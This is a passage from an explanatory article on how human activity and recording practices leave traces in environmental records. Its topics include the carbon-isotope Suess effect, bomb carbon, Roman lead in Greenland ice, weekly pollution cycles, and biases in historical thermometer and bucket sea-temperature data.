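Schwartz and colleagues calculate that the total amount of carbon-14 in the air rose by about 2.8% during the same 50 years, even though its share of all carbon fell. The amount rose because fossil carbon diluted the carbon-14 in the air, so the ocean and the land took up less carbon-14 than they gave back. Someone who plotted only the amount would see an increase and could easily miss the effect of fossil fuel.

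The carbon-13 measure fell by 1.8‰ between 1850 and 2015, mostly after 1950. Some earlier studies had found a larger drop, partly because laboratories calibrate against calcite, a mineral they must first convert to carbon dioxide, and differences in the conversion can shift results by more than 0.1‰. Graven and colleagues reduced the problem by taking the old and recent values from the same laboratory and measuring the offsets before adding data from others. Like the effects of observers' habits on temperature records, these differences between laboratories are a human trace left by the recording process.

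### Bomb carbon

While Suess was studying the dilution, nuclear tests were making large amounts of carbon-14. Neutrons from a hydrogen bomb react with nitrogen in the air just as neutrons from cosmic rays do. During heavy testing, bombs produced carbon-14 at roughly a hundred times the natural rate.

Most of this bomb carbon came from a few very large tests shortly before the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Δ¹⁴C in the Northern Hemisphere reached an annual average of 835‰ in 1964–1965, so the air contained 1.8 times the standard share of carbon-14. *Making the case for an International Decade of Radiocarbon* (Eglinton, Graven and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a near doubling within a few years. The peak was lower in the tropics, at about 700‰, because most of the tests took place in the north and air takes about a year to mix between the hemispheres.

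After 1965 the level of ¹⁴C in the atmosphere fell quickly as bomb carbon spread into the ocean, plants and soils. By the 1990s most of it had mixed in, and dilution by carbon from fossil fuels became the main cause of the decline, which has continued at about 5‰ a year. The difference between the hemispheres has also reversed. Δ¹⁴C is now about 5‰ lower in northern air than in southern air, because people burn most fossil fuel in the north.

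The effects of nuclear tests and fossil fuels are easiest to separate in a model. Graven and colleagues simulated the atmosphere once without the tests and once without fossil fuels.

| Case | Δ¹⁴C of air in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Observed | about 15‰ |
| Fossil fuels but no nuclear tests | −130‰ |
| Nuclear tests but no fossil fuels | about 165‰ |

The carbon-14 level in air from 2015 is close to that of 1850 only because two large human disturbances nearly cancelled each other. An analyst who measured only carbon-14 in a single sample from 2015 could conclude that people had hardly changed it. The record of carbon-14 over time shows the disturbance, as does the carbon-13 in the same sample.

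Bomb carbon also worked as a clock while its level was falling steeply. Forensic scientists can estimate when a tissue formed by comparing its carbon-14 with the yearly record of carbon-14 in the air. Ecologists use bomb carbon to learn how long carbon stays in soil, and oceanographers use it to measure how fast gas passes between air and sea.

### New material that looks old

As the share of carbon-14 falls below its pre-industrial level, new organic material begins to look old in radiocarbon dating. At a decline of 5‰ a year, the apparent age of a fresh leaf rises by about 40 years with each calendar year.

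In 2015 the climate scientist Heather Graven projected that if emissions stayed high, Δ¹⁴C in the air would fall below −230‰ by 2100, and new material would have the same radiocarbon age as material up to 2,000 years old. By 2050, a new piece of cloth could have the same radiocarbon age as one made in about 1050. If governments cut emissions enough to keep warming below 2°C, Δ¹⁴C would fall to about −20‰ in the 2030s and then stay nearly steady. That would limit the dating ambiguity to less than two centuries, but researchers could no longer use bomb carbon to date new samples, since samples from different years would have nearly the same Δ¹⁴C.

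Measurements since 2015 have moved in the projected direction. Eglinton and colleagues reported in 2023 that the share of carbon-14 in the air was dropping below its pre-industrial level, and Schwartz and colleagues put it below that level in 2024. The air now has a lower share of carbon-14 than the surface ocean or the plants and soils on land, which reverses the natural order. It is too early to tell which of Graven's scenarios will happen, because they differ most later in the century.

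Fresh leaves show the same decline. *Fading of the 14C bomb peak* (Hajdas, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 150 samples of leaves, flowers and grass that students and colleagues collected over ten years, mostly in Europe. Carbon-14 fell in every place they sampled repeatedly, and it dropped below the pre-industrial level earlier in some places than in others.

Köhler (2016), in *Using the Suess effect on the stable carbon isotope*, proposed a way to tell new material from old. Burning fossil fuel lowers the air's Δ¹⁴C by about 50‰ for each 1‰ it lowers δ¹³C. Continued emissions would produce a combination of these values that air never had in the past 50,000 years. If a sample has a radiocarbon age of less than about 5,000 years, the laboratory should therefore also check its δ¹³C. An unusually low value would mean that the sample is recent, and a normal value would mean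 that it is ancient.

The method should work well for trapped air, where the fall in carbon-13 is already large compared with the measurement error. Plant material is harder to test because most trees have δ¹³C values about 14‰ lower than those of grasses that use a different kind of photosynthesis, while the value for air has changed by only about 2‰ since 1850. Köhler accepts that a laboratory would need to know what range to expect for the material it was testing.

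He also names two exceptions. The first is the deep Indian and Pacific Oceans, which change so slowly that future values would overlap with past ones. Some Pacific water may also have had very little carbon-14 during the last ice age, possibly because volcanic vents on the sea floor released old carbon. The second would arise if policy led people to grow large amounts of fuel crops, burn them and bury the carbon dioxide. This would remove more carbon-12 than carbon-13 from the air and could reverse the fall in carbon-13. If it did, the carbon-13 test would stop working and archaeologists would need other evidence.

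Scientists in other fields already have to correct for the change. *Diet variation in a critically endangered marine predator* compared the diets of Māui dolphins across several years, adjusting the carbon-13 values of tissue samples by 0.011‰ for each year. Without the correction, a change in the world's fuel use could be mistaken for a change in what the dolphins ate.

### Traffic in a leaf

Fossil carbon dioxide is most concentrated near where people burn the fuel, so carbon-14 can also measure local emissions. An analyst compares air from a city with cleaner air from upwind:

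C_fossil = C × (Δ_clean − Δ_city) / (Δ_clean + 1,000‰)

Here C is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the city, and the two Δ values are the Δ¹⁴C of the clean and city air. At 430 ppm, a difference of 25‰ corresponds to about 11 ppm of carbon dioxide from fossil fuel. Scientists then correct for other sources, including nuclear power stations, which release a little carbon-14 and can make the fossil fuel estimate too low.

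This method provides an independent check on the emissions governments report. In California, estimates from a network of towers agreed with the official figures. An estimate for the whole United States also agreed with the official total but was significantly higher than some other widely used estimates. German scientists have compared the air in Heidelberg with air at a station in the Swiss Alps since 1986 and found little change in the city's fossil carbon dioxide, in line with reported emissions.

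Leaves are much easier to collect than air. Hajdas and colleagues found that samples from a tree on a busy Zurich street and leaves from a motorway petrol station had about 3% less carbon-14 than clean Alpine air, while a sample from a park near the street had only 1.1% less. A rowan berry from a 2008 wedding bouquet was low enough in carbon-14 that they suspected the florist had picked it beside a road or car park.

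They report dilution of up to 10% near heavy traffic, but that figure comes from one sample, from Bangkok. A sample from Trieste showed 5.6%, and all the others from outside Switzerland showed 4% or less. The Bangkok figure is only approximate because the team compared every leaf with the same Swiss mountain station. A 10% dilution would make the leaf look about 900 years older than one from the Alps.

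### Ruling out volcanoes and the ocean

Volcanic gas, like fossil fuel, contains no carbon-14, and deep seawater contains less than air does. The fall in carbon-14 alone therefore cannot prove that fossil fuels caused the rise in carbon dioxide. The other evidence comes from carbon-13 and oxygen.

Burning uses up oxygen. In the late 1980s Ralph Keeling, one of Graven's co-authors, began measuring oxygen in air precisely enough to detect the loss. The air loses roughly 20 of every million oxygen molecules each year, far too few to affect breathing. An erupting volcano releases carbon dioxide without using a matching amount of oxygen. A warming ocean releases both gases, because warm water holds less of either.

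| Main source of the added carbon dioxide | Carbon-13 share in air | Carbon-14 share in air | Oxygen in air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | falls | falls | falls |
| Forests and soils | falls | changes little | falls |
| Volcanoes | rises slightly | falls | changes little |
| Ocean | changes little or rises | falls if the water is old | changes little or rises |
| Observed (carbon-14 before 1950) | falls | falls | falls |

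Only fossil fuels match every column. Volcanoes don't match the carbon-13 column because gas from deep in the Earth typically has a value of about −5‰, which is higher than that of present-day air. The ocean doesn't match it either, because dissolved carbon is richer in carbon-13 than the air, and the carbon dioxide now leaving the water is richer in carbon-13 than the carbon dioxide entering it. Exchange with the sea is therefore slowing the fall in atmospheric carbon-13. The carbon-14 column stops at 1950 because carbon-14 from nuclear bomb tests later masked the dilution caused by fossil carbon.

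Volcanoes also emit too little carbon dioxide to explain its rise in the atmosphere. In *Volcanic Versus Anthropogenic Carbon Dioxide* (2011), the volcanologist Terrance Gerlach gave a range of 0.13 to 0.44 billion tonnes a year for all the world's volcanoes. The Global Carbon Project forecasts 38.2 billion tonnes from fossil fuels and cement in 2026, more than 85 times the top of that range.

Simple accounting is even more persuasive evidence than isotopes that the ocean is not the main source of the rise in carbon dioxide. About half of the carbon dioxide people emit each year stays in the air, and the ocean and land absorb the rest. If the ocean were the main source, the air would have gained more carbon than people emitted, or another sink would have had to absorb carbon from both people and the ocean. The oxygen record supports the same conclusion. Oxygen is falling faster than carbon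 dioxide is rising, as expected if the ocean absorbs some of the carbon dioxide without releasing oxygen.

Deforestation and other changes in land use are also projected to add 5.1 billion tonnes in 2026, about 12% of the human total. Carbon from a recently felled forest has nearly the same share of carbon-14 as the air, so the carbon-14 record is of little use for measuring these emissions.

### The deep Atlantic

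Industrial carbon has left a trace well below the ocean's surface. MARUM's *The Fingerprint of Anthropogenic Carbon Dioxide Emissions Reaches the Deep North Atlantic* (2026) describes a study by Emma Bavoux and colleagues at a marine research centre in Bremen. They measured carbon-13 in water samples from two voyages in 2017 and 2018, along a line across the North Atlantic at about 48° north.

Nobody sampled this water before industrialization, so the team had to estimate how much of its carbon-13 value came from human activity. They used earlier measurements of sulfur hexafluoride, an industrial gas that has been accumulating in the air for decades. Water that touched the air more recently contains more of the gas, so these measurements helped them estimate how much fossil carbon the water could have absorbed.

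The Suess effect was present in nearly all the water studied. In the west, cold surface water sinks near Labrador and after flowing through the strait between Greenland and Iceland. There the effect had lowered the carbon-13 measure by about 0.3 to 0.6‰, between a sixth and a third of the change in the air. One large eddy in the Labrador Sea carried a clear signal down to 2,000 metres. The effect was very weak or undetectable in the old deep water of the eastern basin, which has probably not touched the air for several hundred years. The amount of human carbon in a water sample therefore depends more on how long ago the water left the surface than on its depth.

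Foraminifera are tiny single-celled organisms that build shells partly from carbon dissolved in the water. *Foraminifera Trace Anthropogenic CO2 in the NW Atlantic by 1950* used their fossil shells from the sea floor to track carbon-13 off eastern North America over 4,000 years. The Suess effect, the fall in the proportion of carbon-13 caused by burning fossil fuels, became distinguishable from natural variation in about 1950, give or take 15 years. It reached 0.45‰, about 30% of the change in the air, and no comparable change appears earlier in the record.

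### Roman lead in Greenland ice

How old a record must be to be free of human traces depends on the substance measured. A shell that formed off North America in 1800 has no detectable fossil carbon, but Greenland ice from the same year contains lead from European mines and furnaces. A record must be about 3,000 years old to be free of lead from human activity.

Ancient metalworkers extracted silver from lead ore by heating it, and some of the lead escaped as fumes. Winds carried fine particles of it to Greenland, where snow buried them in yearly layers. *Greenland Ice Evidence of Hemispheric Lead Pollution* (Hong et al., 1994) reports about four times the natural level of lead in ice from roughly 500 BCE to 300 CE. Later work matched the lead's isotopes to mines in Spain, which Carthage and then Rome controlled.

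The early studies had too few samples to follow individual events. McConnell and colleagues melted a Greenland ice core continuously and measured lead several times for each year between 1100 BCE and 800 CE (*Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars, and imperial expansion during antiquity*, 2018). They then used a wind model to estimate how much lead Europe had released.

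Emissions began to rise as the Phoenicians expanded across the Mediterranean. They increased faster under Carthage and Rome and peaked during the first two centuries of the Roman Empire. Wars and political crises interrupted the rise, especially during the Republic. Emissions then plunged during the Antonine Plague, which began in 165 CE, and again during another plague in the third century. They stayed low for more than 500 years. The silver content of Roman coins fell over the same period, which supports the view that the ice record reflects silver production.

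McConnell and colleagues interpret the record as evidence of economic growth that ended with the Antonine Plague. The isotopes, coins and timing all agree, so the link to mining is strong, but the link to the whole economy is weaker. Lead emissions could also fall because a mine flooded or its best ore ran out, and farming, which employed most people, left no lead in the ice. Researchers can date the interruptions from the ice, but they need written history to identify one of them as a plague.

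Lead levels rose again in the Middle Ages and fell during later plagues. A 2019 study by McConnell's group, based on 13 Arctic ice cores, found that lead pollution increased 250- to 300-fold between the early Middle Ages and the 1970s. Limits on pollution, including the removal of lead from petrol, have since cut it by more than 80%, but it is still about 60 times the early medieval level. Antarctica stayed clean for much longer, but industrial lead had arrived by 1889, more than 20 years before the first explorers reached the South Pole.

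### Did early farmers change the air?

Human influence on greenhouse gases is usually dated from about 1750. The climate scientist William Ruddiman argued in *The Anthropogenic Greenhouse Era Began Thousands of Years Ago* (2003) that this date is far too late.

Old air trapped in polar ice shows that carbon dioxide began to rise about 8,000 years ago and methane about 5,000 years ago. According to Ruddiman, both gases fell at the comparable stage of earlier warm periods between ice ages. He attributed the difference to farmers, who cleared forests and later flooded fields to grow rice. He estimated that they had added about 40 parts per million of carbon dioxide and 250 parts per billion of methane before industry began. Only about half of the carbon dioxide figure is a measured rise, and the rest is a fall that he believes would have happened without people.

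Carbon from cleared forests is low in carbon-13, so a large release should have lowered the share of carbon-13 in the air. In *Stable isotope constraints on Holocene carbon cycle changes from an Antarctic ice core*, Elsig and colleagues (2009) found that it fell by only about 0.05‰ while carbon dioxide rose by 20 ppm. They concluded that most of the rise came from slow changes in ocean chemistry after the last ice age and from coral reef growth, with only a small contribution from the land.

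Ruddiman and his supporters replied that the carbon-13 record shows only the net change in carbon on land. Northern peat bogs were growing during the same period and taking up carbon low in carbon-13, which could have hidden a similar amount released by farmers. This is possible, but only if two large and uncertain quantities nearly canceled for thousands of years.

Critics also doubted that so few people could have cleared enough forest. Over several thousand years the ocean absorbs most of any carbon added to the air, so even a 20 ppm rise would require releasing at least 200 billion tonnes of carbon. Supporters answered that early farmers used much more land per person than later ones, because they cleared a plot, exhausted its soil and moved on. Estimates of early forest clearance vary widely with the amount of land assumed per person.

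The two sides also disagree about which earlier warm period is the right comparison. Critics have pointed to one about 400,000 years ago, when carbon dioxide stayed high for a long time even though no one farmed. Ruddiman prefers one nearly 800,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit was more like today's and carbon dioxide fell. Half of his 40 ppm figure depends on this choice.

His case is stronger for methane. Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Constraints on the Late Holocene Anthropogenic Contribution to the Atmospheric Methane Budget*, compared methane in ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the difference between the two indicates how far north the sources were. They found that only natural and human sources together could explain the increase before industry. Their records cover only the last few thousand years, so they do not establish what started the rise 5,000 years ago.

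The conquest of the Americas offers another test, since forests should take up carbon when farmers disappear. Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying in the Americas after 1492*, estimated that about 90% of the Indigenous population died within a century or so, mainly from disease, and that trees then grew back on some 56 million hectares of abandoned land. They calculated that this regrowth removed about 3.5 ppm of carbon dioxide from the air, and linked it to a drop of 7 to 10 ppm seen in ice from around 1600.

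King and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling ice core CO2 and land-use change following New World-Old World contact*, measured another Antarctic core and found that carbon dioxide fell gradually, by about 0.5 ppm per decade between 1516 and 1670, rather than suddenly. A few unusually low readings in the earlier core had probably exaggerated the drop. The slower decline fits models of abandoned farmland better than a sudden one would, so the finding strengthened the case that people had affected the atmosphere before industry. But a change of this size does not show that farmers caused the much larger rise that Ruddiman attributed to them.

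## How do the working week and observers' habits enter weather records?

The seven-day week is a human convention. Days and years follow the Earth's motion, but no known astronomical or meteorological cycle repeats every seven days. A quarter of the Moon's 29.53-day cycle lasts about 7.4 days, so it drifts a full day from the calendar week in under three weeks. Low-pressure systems often last about a week, but they don't consistently start on the same weekday. Sanchez-Lorenzo, Laux and colleagues (2012) reviewed about 40 studies in *Assessing large-scale weekly cycles in meteorological variables* and knew of no natural process that produces a constant seven-day cycle over long periods. A weekly cycle that stayed in step with the calendar for years in a weather record would therefore be good evidence of human influence, as were the weekly rhythms in ground vibration and the Parkes perytons.

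### Testing for a seven-day cycle

The simplest test for a weekly cycle is to average a record separately for each day of the week and compare the seven results. They will never be exactly equal. Daniel, Portmann and colleagues, in *Approaches to evaluating weekly cycle significance*, point out that even randomly generated records have weekly cycles in this sense.

Chance alone can produce surprisingly large weekly cycles. If daily temperatures typically differ from the seasonal average by σ, and a record covers N weeks, each weekday's average has a random error of about σ/√N. For a σ of 4°C and a record of 15 years, or about 780 weeks, the error is 0.14°C. If each day's weather were independent, the warmest and coolest weekdays would typically differ by nearly 0.4°C without any human influence. Because neighbouring days actually have similar weather, the chance differences tend to form a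 smooth rise and fall over the week, which looks more like a real cycle than random scatter would.

The seven days of the week form 21 pairs. In independent random data, an analyst who picked the two most different days and applied a standard test with a 5% false alarm rate would find a "significant" difference more than 40% of the time. Trying several seasons, regions and decades raises the risk further.

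Analysts can test a weekly cycle by sorting the same record into artificial weeks of six or eight days. Nobody works to those schedules, so if they produce equally strong cycles, the seven-day result is little evidence of a working-week effect. Analysts can also cut the record into blocks, shuffle them thousands of times and count how often a cycle as strong as the observed one appears. The blocks preserve the similarity between neighbouring days, while shuffling breaks the link with the days of the week, provided the block length is not a multiple of seven.

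### Days of rest seen from orbit

Air pollution in many cities easily passes these tests. Engines and power stations produce nitrogen dioxide, which lasts from a few hours to about a day in the lower atmosphere, so high levels indicate a source nearby. Beirle, Platt and colleagues (*Weekly cycle of NO2 by GOME measurements*, 2003) used six years of data from a European satellite instrument that measures sunlight reflected from the Earth. Nitrogen dioxide absorbs particular wavelengths of that light. They estimated how much of the gas was in the upper atmosphere, subtracted it, and averaged the rest by day of the week.

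In the United States, Europe and Japan, levels on Sundays were about 25 to 50% lower than on working days, and in Milan they were 60% lower. In Israel the minimum fell on Saturday, the Jewish day of rest. In cities with an Islamic tradition, levels dipped slightly on Fridays. These differences between cultures are strong evidence of a human cause, since an instrument fault or a natural cycle would be unlikely to match local religious practice.

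Beirle and colleagues found no weekly cycle in China's pollution, although China also has a seven-day week and a weekend. They suggest that most of the pollution there came from power stations and heavy industry, which run every day. Pollution in these data can therefore come from human activity without showing a weekly cycle. In winter, the plume over the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany almost vanished on Sundays, which points to traffic. Pollution from Austria to Poland hardly changed, and the team attributed it to heating.

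Some of the patterns came from the satellite's orbit. The satellite repeated its ground track every 35 days, exactly five weeks, so each day of the week had its own set of viewing positions for a given place. Each measurement covered an area of 320 by 40 km, and on some weekdays that area included more of a polluted region than on others. This probably explains the unusually high Tuesday values in Essen and Wednesday values in Sheffield. Clouds can also hide pollution, but average cloud cover over Germany was almost the same on Sundays (45.7%) as on weekdays (45.0%).

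Later satellites could resolve individual cities better. *Satellites reveal changes in the NO2 weekly cycle over cities*, a summary from Belgium's space aeronomy institute (BIRA-IASB), reports significant weekly cycles in 115 of 274 cities. The cycle has weakened in Europe and the United States and strengthened in regions where emissions are growing fast. Cleaner vehicles may explain part of the weakening, because when traffic emits less NO2, a larger share comes from sources that run all week. Beirle and Wagner (2011), in *Weekly cycle of NO2 observed from space*, note that the size of the weekend drop helps distinguish traffic from industry.

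### Does the weather follow the week?

If pollution has a weekly cycle, the weather might too. In 1929 a British researcher, Ashworth, reported up to 13% less rain on Sundays in Rochdale, a mill town near Manchester, and attributed the difference to smoke and hot gases from the chimneys. Sanchez-Lorenzo and colleagues date the modern search for weekly cycles over much larger areas to a 1994 paper in *Nature*, which found that temperatures across the Northern Hemisphere differed by about 0.02°C between Wednesdays and Sundays.

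The best-known European claim comes from *An unexpected pattern of distinct weekly periodicities in climatological variables in Germany*, a 2007 paper by Bäumer and Vogel. They averaged data from 12 weather stations for 1991 to 2005 and found weekly cycles in temperature, sunshine, cloud and rain. The pattern appeared even at the station on the Zugspitze, a remote Alpine peak, which they took as evidence that local city heat was not the only cause.

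The agreement between stations is weaker evidence than it seems, because one weather system can cover all of Germany. If n stations have an average correlation of r with one another, their average contains about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent stations. For 12 stations with a correlation of 0.8, the result is about 1.2. The statistical test in the German study treated the stations as independent, which made chance patterns look significant. A critic shuffled long records from two Swiss stations and showed that chance could produce even stronger cycles than the German ones. Bäumer and Vogel replied that two Swiss stations could not settle the question for Germany. A later study of Germany and eight other countries found weekly temperature cycles in most of them but none in rainfall, which contradicted part of the original result.

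Most proposed explanations involve aerosols, the fine particles in smoke and exhaust. Cloud droplets form on these particles, so in polluted air the same water is spread over more, smaller droplets, which take longer to grow into rain. A shallow cloud may then produce less rain. In a deep summer storm, more of the water may rise high enough to freeze, and freezing releases heat that strengthens the storm. Pollution could therefore either reduce or increase rain on weekdays, so the explanation is easy to fit to almost any result. In *Identifying weekly cycles in meteorological variables*, Daniel, Portmann and colleagues warn against accepting such a mechanism without a proper test and against choosing a region after seeing where the cycles are strongest.

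The evidence for the mechanism is mixed. Satellites have measured aerosol differences of about 8% between the haziest and clearest days of the week over central Europe and the US East Coast. But the number of particles that can form cloud droplets had no significant weekly cycle at European background stations. When researchers reduced weekend emissions by about a third in two climate models, the amount of aerosol followed a weekly cycle, but temperature and rainfall had no significant one.

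The strongest evidence for a weekly weather cycle comes from summers in the south-eastern United States. Using satellite data from 1998 to 2005, researchers found more rain there on weekdays than at weekends, especially in the afternoon, and the opposite pattern over the nearby Atlantic. The same group found related cycles in lightning, storm height, tornadoes and hail, and used statistical methods that allowed for multiple tests. A study of 219 US stations from 1951 to 1992 found no weekly rainfall cycle, but it covered an earlier period and tested stations one by one, so it might have missed a faint regional effect.

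Elsewhere, claims of weekly weather cycles conflict in size, timing and even direction. *Are there weekly cycles in occurrence frequencies of large-scale circulation types?* (2012) found no more weekly cycles in European weather patterns from 1957 to 2002 than chance would produce. Journals are less likely to receive or publish studies that find no cycle, so a count of positive papers exaggerates the evidence. Weekly cycles in pollution are well established, but the 2012 review did not settle whether weekly weather cycles exist over large areas.

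### Reading a thermometer on land

An observer's routine can change a temperature record without affecting the weather. Many volunteer stations have used thermometers that hold the highest and lowest temperatures since the last reset. If an observer resets one at 5 pm on Monday, when the air is still at 32°C, and Tuesday's high is only 25°C, the thermometer will show a maximum of 32°C at 5 pm on Tuesday, so Monday's heat is counted twice. Similarly, an observer who resets it in the early morning can count a cold night twice.

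Reading a thermometer at the same time each day adds a roughly constant error, which does not affect the temperature trend. But during the twentieth century many American volunteer observers switched from afternoon to morning readings. The switch replaced a warm bias with a cold one and introduced a false cooling trend into the US record.

Moving a weather station, for instance from a city roof to an airport, can cause a sudden jump in its record. Urban growth affects the record more gradually, as more buildings and pavements store heat. A Japanese study in Sanchez-Lorenzo and colleagues' review found that temperatures differed between weekdays and weekends in densely populated areas, but not significantly at more rural stations. City temperature readings can therefore reflect the working week directly, even if the weather over a whole region does not.

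Climate scientists correct for such changes by homogenisation. They usually compare each station with its neighbours:

D(t) = T_A(t) − T_B(t)

T_A and T_B are the temperatures at two nearby stations, and D is the difference between them. A warm year raises both temperatures and mostly cancels out in D. If someone moves station A, D jumps and stays at its new level. An analyst cannot tell from a single pair which station changed, but if A jumps relative to B, C and several others at the same time, the change was probably at A. The analyst then shifts the earlier part of A's record by the size of the jump.

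Station histories provide one check, since many jumps should match a known move or a new instrument. Researchers also create artificial records with hidden errors of known size and test whether the software finds them without flagging false ones. The method is weakest for gradual urban warming, because if most neighbouring stations are also in growing towns, the differences between stations may show no change.

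### Buckets and engine rooms

Oceans cover more than 70% of the Earth, so old ship readings have a large effect on estimates of global temperature. Before the Second World War, sailors usually hauled up a bucket of seawater and put a thermometer in it. The water cooled by evaporation while they waited. Carella and colleagues (2018) put the average error at about −0.1°C in the 1850s and −0.4°C in the 1940s. The error grew because faster ships increased the airflow past the bucket and because canvas buckets, which insulate poorly, replaced wooden ones. In typical conditions, after three minutes on deck, water in a canvas bucket can be about 0.5°C cooler than water in a wooden one.

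Some ships' crews measured sea temperature in buckets of seawater, and others measured the water that cooled the ship's engines. Heat from the ship usually made the engine-room readings too warm. The two methods can even show opposite trends. Davis, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *The Importance of Unresolved Biases in Twentieth-Century Sea Surface Temperature Observations*, found that engine-room readings fell considerably between 1950 and 1975, while uncorrected bucket readings rose.

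Engine-room readings suddenly became common during the Second World War, so the uncorrected record has a false warm period from 1941 to 1945. Sandford and Rayner (2026), in *Addressing the World War 2 Warm Anomaly in HadSST.4.2.0.0*, describe the Met Office's latest attempt to remove it. They compared the wartime average with the midpoint between the averages for the five years before and the five years after. In the previous version of the dataset, the wartime average was typically 0.21°C above that midpoint. An earlier study had estimated the real difference to be between −0.01 and 0.18°C.

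The Met Office publishes 200 versions of the dataset with different plausible corrections. The older versions assumed that engine-room readings during the war were between 0 and 0.5°C too warm. Sandford and Rayner raised the lower limit to 0.2°C and applied the same range to all years before 1950. This change and a correction to Japanese data from the 1930s reduced the number of versions with unrealistically warm wartime temperatures from 106 to 31. But they chose the new limit because it brought wartime temperatures closer to the expected range, so the improvement does not independently confirm it. They argue that the few small studies from before 1950 are equally consistent with the old and new limits.

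### The missing decimals

Chan, Kent and colleagues (2019), in *Correcting datasets leads to more homogeneous early-twentieth-century sea surface warming*, traced much of the uneven ocean warming recorded between 1908 and 1941 to the way people had taken and stored the readings. Before the corrections, the North Atlantic appeared to have warmed about twice as fast as the global average, while the north-western Pacific appeared to have cooled. Climate models did not reproduce this pattern, and some researchers had attributed it to large natural swings in ocean temperature.

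The team sorted bucket readings into 46 groups by country and "deck", a term left over from the decks of punch cards that once stored them. They paired readings that ships from different groups had taken within 300 km and two days of each other. Apart from the effects of place, date and time of day, the paired readings should on average be the same. The team made 6.1 million of these comparisons for 1908 to 1941 and found significant offsets in 21 of the groups.

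The most important offset was in the Kobe Collection, a large set of Japanese ship records. In the North Pacific, its readings agreed with those of other ships until about 1930, but from 1935 to 1941 they were 0.28°C too cold. The last digits of the readings explain this error. Up to 1932 the temperatures had decimals, but almost none ended in .5. Thermometers read in whole degrees Fahrenheit leave this pattern, because no whole Fahrenheit degree converts to a Celsius value that ends in .5 when rounded to one decimal place. From 1933, more than 99% of the readings came from a different deck, number 118, and were in whole degrees Celsius.

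Harvard SEAS's *Bucket list*, an article from the university's engineering school, explains that more of the readings came from naval ships in the years before the war, and that the US Air Force later digitised them. The manual for the deck shows that the process, carried out in the 1960s, dropped the decimals instead of rounding. A reading of 15.9°C became 15°C. If all ten final digits are equally common, the average loss is

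(0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 0.9) / 10 = 0.45°C

Rounding to the nearest degree would have caused almost no error on average. Chan and colleagues expected a loss of 0.46°C based on the digits in the older deck, but measured an offset of 0.35 ± 0.07°C. They suggest that other differences between the groups explain the gap.

The error was hard to notice because scientists often check sea temperatures against air temperatures that ships recorded at night, and whoever digitised the deck had dropped the decimals from those too.

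Chan and colleagues also corrected the Atlantic data. German readings from 1920 to 1941 were too warm, and readings from a group of unknown nationality, which made up 41% of North Atlantic readings between 1908 and 1912, were too cold. Both errors exaggerated the warming. The table gives temperature trends over 1908 to 1941, before and after the team corrected for differences between groups.

| Region | Before (°C) | After (°C) | Nearby land (°C) |
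|---|---|---|---|
| Global ocean | 0.51 | 0.56 | – |
| North Atlantic | 0.85 | 0.66 | – |
| North Pacific | 0.31 | 0.56 | – |
| North-western Pacific | −0.35 | −0.02 | – |
| Sea off East Asia | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sea off the eastern United States | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.32 |

The land temperatures are a good test because the team did not use them to calculate the corrections. Off East Asia the match became almost exact, and the correlation between yearly sea and land temperatures rose from 0.67 to 0.85. Off the eastern United States, the corrected sea still warmed about twice as fast as the land, so errors probably remain there. The corrections changed the global trend by only 0.05°C but more than tripled its estimated uncertainty, from 0.03 to 0.10°C, because averaging more readings from one group cannot remove an error they all share.

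Sandford and Rayner now add 0.45°C to every reading from deck 118, which raises the global sea temperature for the 1930s by about 0.1°C. They also correct a later deck in which someone had calculated the sea temperature from the air temperature and the difference between the two, dropping a half degree. For that deck, they add 0.25°C if the sea was warmer than the air and subtract it if the sea was colder.

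### A cold start to the century

An earlier error affects most of the world's oceans. Sippel, Kent and colleagues (2024), in *Early-twentieth-century cold bias in ocean surface temperature observations*, trained a statistical method on climate simulations to estimate the global average temperature from incomplete data. They then applied it separately to readings from land stations and readings from ships. The two estimates agreed closely in most periods, but between 1900 and 1930 the ocean estimate was about 0.26°C colder. None of 602 climate simulations reproduced such a long-lasting gap between land and ocean temperatures. Corals and other natural records did not support a global cooling of the oceans either.

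Sea temperature readings thought to be mainly American were colder than those from any other source between 1880 and 1919. The instructions given to observers are a likely explanation. In 1906, the US Weather Bureau told crews to keep the thermometer in the bucket of water on deck for at least three minutes, long enough for the water to cool considerably. Chan, Gebbie and Huybers (2025) found further evidence in the gap between day and night readings, because the size of that gap depends on the type of bucket. They concluded that most ships had switched from wooden to canvas buckets by the early 1900s, about two decades earlier than scientists had assumed. Standard corrections for those years were therefore too small.

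Scientists disagree about how to handle this cold period. According to *Choosing the Right Sea Surface Temperature Dataset* (Chan, Kent and colleagues, 2026), only two of the main dataset families specifically correct for it, and both use land temperatures to do so. Sandford and Rayner deliberately keep the Met Office's ocean record independent of land data. This leaves the cold period in place but lets researchers check the ocean and land records against each other. If every ocean dataset were adjusted to match the land, agreement between ocean and land records would no longer be evidence that either was right.

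### Why the warming remains

These errors are large enough to change the apparent warming of particular regions and decades, but not to create the long-term trend. Sippel and colleagues estimated that the world warmed by 1.06°C between 1850–1900 and 2011–2020 using only land stations, and by 1.10°C using only ships and buoys. Neither city heat nor the buckets used to sample seawater can explain the warming in both records. The two estimates are not completely independent, because the team trained both on the same climate models, but the measurements and their errors are very different.

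Most of the ocean corrections also make the past warmer. The Met Office dataset that Sippel and colleagues used adds about 0.34°C to sea temperatures between 1900 and 1940, which reduces the estimated warming since then. Recent land corrections are smaller and have the opposite effect, because they make the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries slightly cooler. In Chan and colleagues' 2026 comparison, the sea surface warmed by 0.8 to 1.0°C between 1850–1900 and 2014–2023, according to newer datasets. Including older datasets widens the range only to 0.7 to 1.0°C.

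Errors in the remaining data can pass into AI weather forecasting models through ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather used to train most of them. ERA5's sea temperatures come from separate datasets, which draw on ship, buoy and satellite measurements. Most of the truncated Japanese readings were taken before 1940, when ERA5 begins, but the wartime engine-room readings fall within its period. Training only on recent decades avoids the era of bucket measurements, though satellite readings also need corrections of several tenths of a degree.

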